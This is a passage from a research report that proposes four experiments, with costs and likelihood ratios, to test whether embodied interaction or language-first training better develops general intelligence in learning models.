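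Because the video replaces text, it adds little to the cost of training. Turning the frames into tokens with a small vision encoder adds about 1%. Acting adds more, because the model must process each frame once to choose an action and again to learn from it. This raises the cost of a run by about 17% if half of its tokens are video and by 33% if all of them are. These figures apply if the model acts in many copies of the simulated world at once. In a single copy running at normal speed, 4,800 hours of acting would take 200 days.

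Three additions would make the results much easier to interpret:

- **Smaller runs.** Repeating everything with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, and again with 300 million and 6 billion, adds only about a tenth to the cost. It shows whether the gaps between learners grow or shrink.
- **A half-budget text model.** A model trained on 10 billion tokens of text and nothing else would show whether video adds anything to the same text.
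- **A shared encoder without language.** Ma and colleagues started from an image model that had never learned from text. All the learners should use one like it, or the experience-only learner will already have learned something from captions.

With these included, the experiment takes about 2,300 GPU-hours and costs about $6,800.

The experimenters would test every model on written reasoning problems, on predicting how objects will move, and on new games. The experience-only model cannot read and the text-only model cannot see, so every model needs a short final course of training on simple text and captioned pictures. This could take 200 million tokens, or 1% of the token budget. The text-only model should also answer the written questions before this course, because the course trains it on pictures.

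Supporters of embodied learning should expect the acting learner to do best at predicting motion and at new games. That result would be unsurprising, and their case would be much stronger if the acting learner also did best on written problems about unrelated subjects, since it reads only half as much as the text-only model. Supporters of language-first learning should expect the text-only model to do best on written problems and to come close on the other tests after the short course.

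A third possible result is that the passive learner does as well as the acting one and both beat the text-only model. That would mean the advantage comes from video rather than from controlling a body. It would fit LeCun's argument for real-world data, but not the claim that intelligence needs a body.

If scores vary by three points between random seeds, five runs of each learner can reliably detect only gaps of about six points or more. The experimenters should agree beforehand to treat smaller gaps as ties.

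The losing side will probably blame the training method, and it may be right. In Ma and colleagues' study of verbs, the best mixture of naming actions and predicting images lost its advantage when they scored the image predictions with a different formula. Its surprise at verbs in new combinations was then 8.57 bits, against 8.59 for naming alone. Each camp should therefore choose the training method for its own learner, with an equal allowance for tuning, before the final tests.

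### A yoked pair of learners

In the equal-budget experiment, an acting learner chooses its actions and knows what they were, while a passive learner does neither. A yoked pair separates these two differences, because both learners receive the same images, actions and rewards in the same order, but only one chooses the actions.

Ostrovski and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have shown that the passive partner usually plays worse, but neither group tested whether it also learns less about its world. One of Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that a program can play worse even when its world model is just as good. They gave the passive program an exact copy of the active program's world model at every step of training. This nearly closed the performance gap when the task was to make a one-legged robot hop, but on a task with a four-legged robot, the passive program still did much worse.

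The new experiment would therefore measure knowledge as well as control. The pair explores a simulated house, where the active learner earns rewards for fetching things. Afterwards, both learners face four tests:

1. Fetch objects in the same house.
2. Fetch objects after the experimenters have moved the furniture and changed what some of the switches do.
3. Answer questions about the house, such as what is behind a door or what will happen if a shelf collapses.
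4. Solve puzzles that have nothing to do with houses.

For the questions and puzzles, the experimenters freeze each network and train an identical small add-on to read out the answers. A network that has learned the layout can then answer correctly even if it steers badly.

Half of the pairs start from random weights and half from language-trained weights. The two partners in each pair need different starting weights, because partners with identical weights and identical updates would remain identical, leaving nothing to compare. Chen and colleagues found that even slight differences at the start were enough to make the passive partner worse. Any two of the five small text-only models from the equal-budget experiment can form a language-trained pair, because each was trained from a different random seed.

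The experiment uses five houses and two kinds of starting weights, with ten pairs for each combination, for a total of 100 pairs, or 200 runs. Chen and colleagues' runs averaged 10 GPU-hours. At that rate the experiment takes 2,000 GPU-hours and costs about $5,900. Each kind of starting weights gets 50 pairs, enough to detect a gap of about two points if the gap is similar in every house.

If acting matters for intelligence in general, the active learner should do better than its partner on the questions and perhaps on the puzzles. If acting matters only for skilled movement, the active learner should do better only on fetching. Supporters of language-first learning should also expect a smaller gap between partners that started with language, because both will have already learned something about moves that neither has tried.

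If the active learner wins, the most likely objection is that the passive learner's data contained too few bad moves. Ostrovski and colleagues' results support this. Their passive program did better, relative to its active partner, when that partner made more random moves. Longer training on the same data made the passive program worse, so its problem wasn't too little training. The experimenters can address the objection by making the active learner explore at random for a fixed share of the time, such as 5% in some pairs and 25% in others. If the active learner's lead on the questions disappears at 25%, data that covers enough bad moves can make up for a lack of control.

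Choosing one's own actions may also be a handicap. *Theory of Space* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on working out the layout of a set of rooms. Both did better when they reasoned from the records of a simple exploring program than when they explored for themselves, and the difference grew with the size of the environment. GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door before it had finished exploring the current room. The models did not update their weights, so the result is about exploration, not long-term learning. It is still a reason to include some pairs in which a well-designed program chooses the actions and both learners are passive.

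### Words against hours in a world with invented physics

The third proposed experiment measures how many words of instruction replace an hour of interaction. A reader can learn from one sentence what a player might need an hour to discover.

The world must be new to the model, because web training data already includes the fact that dropped things fall. Researchers have begun to build such worlds. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) describes a test in which a language model runs experiments on simulated particles, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts their motion. According to *EvoSCM* (2026), the test has 22 worlds, half of them private, with features such as unusual forces, hidden sources and laws that change over time. *MaD Physics* (2026) also alters physical laws, and it limits the number and quality of measurements a model can take. It found that four Gemini models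 had trouble exploring and collecting data in an organised way.

*DiscoverPhysics* can already measure the value of choosing experiments, because it includes a mode in which the model sees the results but does not choose the experiments. The new design would add a comparison between experiments and a manual.

The learner is a small language-trained model that updates its weights as it practises. It receives a manual of 0, 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 words, then up to eight hours of interaction in simulated time, at ten actions a second (36,000 an hour). The experimenters test it before the interaction starts and after every hour, so the same runs show what it can do with the manual alone, interaction alone and both.

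They then plot two learning curves, one with a given manual and one without, and measure the horizontal distance between them. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) used this method to work out how many training examples a written description of a task could replace, and found that the answer was often in the hundreds. The calculation is:

hours replaced = area between the curves ÷ height of the range of scores that both curves cover

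Suppose a learner without a manual scores 50% after two hours, 60% after four and 70% after eight. With a 600-word manual, it reaches the same scores after 0.5, 1 and 3.5 hours. The area between the two curves is 60 hour-points. Dividing that by the 20-point range of scores shows that the manual replaces three hours on average, or one hour for every 200 words. This rate will vary, since the first hundred words probably replace more time than the last hundred.

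Two studies of people give a rough idea of what to expect. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, organised 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives in each of ten unfamiliar video games and could leave a message for the next player. In most games, the chains got about as far as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly the same total number of lives. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, so the eighth player had about six sentences in place of the 14 lives that the earlier players had used.

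Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, tested 120 people on ten similar games. Advice from an earlier player cut the typical number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. It helped most in games with obscure rules or many dangers, and least in games that needed quick reactions. But about 11% of the messages contained mistakes, and a player who had read that some harmless green blocks were dangerous avoided them for the first three attempts.

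For machines, the largest published reduction in training comes from *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023). Its software read the official manuals of Atari games and gave a game-playing program extra rewards for touching the right objects. The Decoder reports that this cut the number of frames needed for training by a factor of about 1,000. That figure doesn't count the reading software's own earlier training, which may have included material about these decades-old games. In contrast, *Gym-V* (2026) found that written rules helped models learn the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban but made them worse at Minesweeper.

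Testing ten worlds with five manual lengths and five seeds takes 250 runs. The worlds should have different hidden laws because, as *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) points out, a new seed in *DiscoverPhysics* changes only the measurement noise. At four GPU-hours a run, the computing would cost about $3,000. Eighty volunteers, half of them with a manual, could try the same worlds for two hours each, which would cost $2,400 at $15 an hour.

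Supporters of language-first learning should expect 1,000 words to replace several hours, at least for prediction and planning. Supporters of embodied learning should expect them to replace less than an hour, and a learner with only the manual to repeat the rules without being able to use them. Both would expect words to help little with hitting a moving target, so the experimenters should calculate a separate rate for that.

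If the manual proves valuable, researchers who think intelligence needs a body can object that it contains somebody else's experience of acting. Invented physics makes this objection easier to answer, because the experimenters can write the manual directly from the simulator's code, without anyone interacting with the simulated world. Its facts would then come from the code, although ordinary words such as "push" and "heavy" would still come from people with bodies.

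If the manual barely helps, language-first researchers will say it was badly written, so the experimenters can ask each camp to write one. They should also test a manual written by people who have played for hours. If that manual works less well than the one written from the code, the difference gives an estimate of how much experienced players leave out.

### New games on a physical Atari machine

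The last proposal uses the joystick robot that Javed and colleagues built to play Atari games. It compares three learners on games that nobody has seen before:

- **From nothing:** a network with random weights that learns by playing, as theirs did.
- **From language:** a network of the same design that learns to play in the same way but starts with weights trained on text.
- **A frontier language model with notes:** its weights never change, but after each attempt it can revise its notes and the program that moves the joystick.

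The language model has to write a program because it would be too slow to choose every move itself. Javed and colleagues' robot picks a new action 15 times a second, or nearly 300,000 times in a five-and-a-half-hour run.

The games have to be new because manuals, reviews and recorded play of old ones are all over the internet. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) makes the general case for testing machines on new games, and predicts that any system that learns a new world quickly will have to plan experiments, much as children do. Three of the six new games could depend mainly on working out hidden rules, and the other three mainly on timing.

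Each learner plays each game five times, for five and a half hours each time. That is 495 hours of play, or about a week on three machines. Javed and colleagues spent about $400 on parts for the robot itself. If each complete machine costs $3,000, including a good desktop computer, the equipment costs $9,000. Toropov paid about $5 an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra control a two-armed robot. If each of the language model's 30 runs includes 20 revisions at that price, the revisions add $3,000.

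The experimenters would measure the score in the first hour, to see how much a head start helps, and in the last hour, to see whether the advantage lasts. They could also have each network play the games one after another and check whether it learns the sixth faster than the first. That would address Carmack's complaint that networks approach every new game as beginners.

Language-first researchers should expect both learners that start from language to lead early and to stay ahead in games with difficult hidden rules. Embodied researchers should expect the learner that starts from nothing to catch up within the five and a half hours, particularly in games where timing matters. If it never catches up in any game, that is evidence against the embodied view. If it catches up in all of them, what the network learned from language had little lasting value for this kind of task.

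Redrawing the games, a control first used on people, would help to explain any head start. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) points out that people bring a great deal of knowledge to a new game, whereas most game-playing programs start with none. MIT Technology Review (2018) reports that Dubey and colleagues redrew a game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like themselves, and in some versions changed the effect of gravity. People then took much longer to finish it. If the network that started from language loses its lead in redrawn games, the lead came from recognising familiar things. If it keeps the lead, language gave it something more general.

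That "something" might still have little to do with language, because almost any training can leave a network with better-organised weights than random numbers. Training a copy on scrambled text would test this and take about two more days on the three machines.

Researchers who think intelligence needs a body could fairly object that the network trained on text had extra training. To address this, the experimenters can give the other network the same amount of computing time on simulated games before the test. A win for the frontier model would be harder to interpret because, although new games rule out memorised solutions, its developer may have trained it on thousands of other games. The conclusion should therefore depend mainly on the comparison between the two small networks.

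### Do results from small models carry over to large ones?

Most of these learners would be tiny by current standards. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text would take 1.5 million times as much computing as one run of the equal-budget experiment. Cheap experiments are useful only if some findings about small models also hold for large ones.

Han and colleagues varied model size and the amount of web text, up to 100 billion tokens, before training the models to interpret images. Larger models and more text both steadily improved performance on general questions about pictures. The ability to read text and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of web text. On counting and spatial problems, the largest models kept improving with more text, while the small ones levelled off early. Testing only the small models would therefore have led to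 the wrong conclusion that more text could not further improve spatial reasoning.

The value of acting may also change with model size. Ostrovski and colleagues found that, on simple control tasks, the gap between active and passive programs shrank when they made the networks wider and grew when they made them deeper. Large language models are both wider and deeper than small ones, so it is hard to say whether acting would matter more or less as models grow.

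Extending a trend line does not solve the problem. The smaller runs in the equal-budget experiment cover a hundredfold range of compute. Suppose the acting learner's lead shrinks steadily over that range. With five seeds at each size and three points of variation between seeds, the estimated lead at each size has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the slope has a standard error of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. Projected to a model 1.5 million times larger, the uncertainty grows to about 10 points, which is probably more than the lead itself. The trend may also not stay linear.

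A model's failure is especially weak evidence about what larger or later models can do. Colas and colleagues also gave their games to an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024. It never solved more than one level of any game, and written advice did not help it significantly. Later language models did better on ARC-AGI-3, a different set of unfamiliar games, than this failure would have suggested. A success is more informative. If a small model learns to use a manual for an invented world without any practice, such learning is possible, and larger models will probably manage it too.

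Experimenters can therefore get more from small models by asking about causes than by predicting scores. For example, they can test whether a passive learner fails because its data leave out bad moves, a mechanism that may operate at any size. They can also repeat the cheapest parts with large models. The invented-physics experiment suits this best, because a frontier model can read the same manuals and run the same experiments without further training. If words replace a similar number of hours for a small model, a frontier model and the human volunteers, model size probably matters little to the answer. If the three rates differ widely, experimenters should not extrapolate from the small model.

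### How far each result should move belief

The table at the end of this section sorts each experiment's possible results into three categories and gives the probability of each category under both views. The probabilities are illustrative, and each camp should replace them with its own before the experiments begin. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the embodied view, and one below 1 favours the language-first view.

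The most dramatic result of the equal-budget experiment may not be the most useful one to look for, because it is unlikely. Someone who began undecided should give only a 15% chance that the acting learner will lead even on unrelated written problems. If it did, they should raise their belief in the embodied view from 50% to 83%. There is a 50% chance that the acting learner will lead only on physical tests and games. Both views predict that result equally well, so it should change nobody's mind.

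The equal-budget experiment would move an undecided person's belief by 10 percentage points, averaged over its possible results. The yoked pair and the Atari games would each move it by 15 points, and the invented physics by 17.5. The driving example the report used to introduce likelihood ratios would move it by five. On these numbers, a laboratory that can afford only one experiment should choose the invented physics, which is also the cheapest.

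Researchers should not simply multiply the ratios from all four experiments, because a single cause, such as small models learning too little from text, could push several results in the same direction. The table leaves out the third possibility, that intelligence needs video but not a body.

| Experiment and result | Probability under embodied view | Probability under language-first view | Likelihood ratio |
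|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal budgets:** acting learner leads on written problems as well as physical tests | 25% | 5% | 5.0 |
| Acting learner leads only on physical tests and games | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Acting learner has no clear lead | 25% | 45% | 0.56 |
| **Yoked pair:** active learner leads on questions or puzzles | 45% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Active learner leads only on control | 40% | 55% | 0.73 |
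| Active learner has no clear lead | 15% | 30% | 0.50 |
| **Invented physics:** 1,000 words replace less than an hour | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 words replace one to four hours | 35% | 40% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 words replace more than four hours | 15% | 45% | 0.33 |
| **New Atari games:** network from nothing catches up in all games | 40% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Network from language stays ahead only in some games | 40% | 45% | 0.89 |
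| Network from language stays ahead in all games | 20% | 45% | 0.44 |
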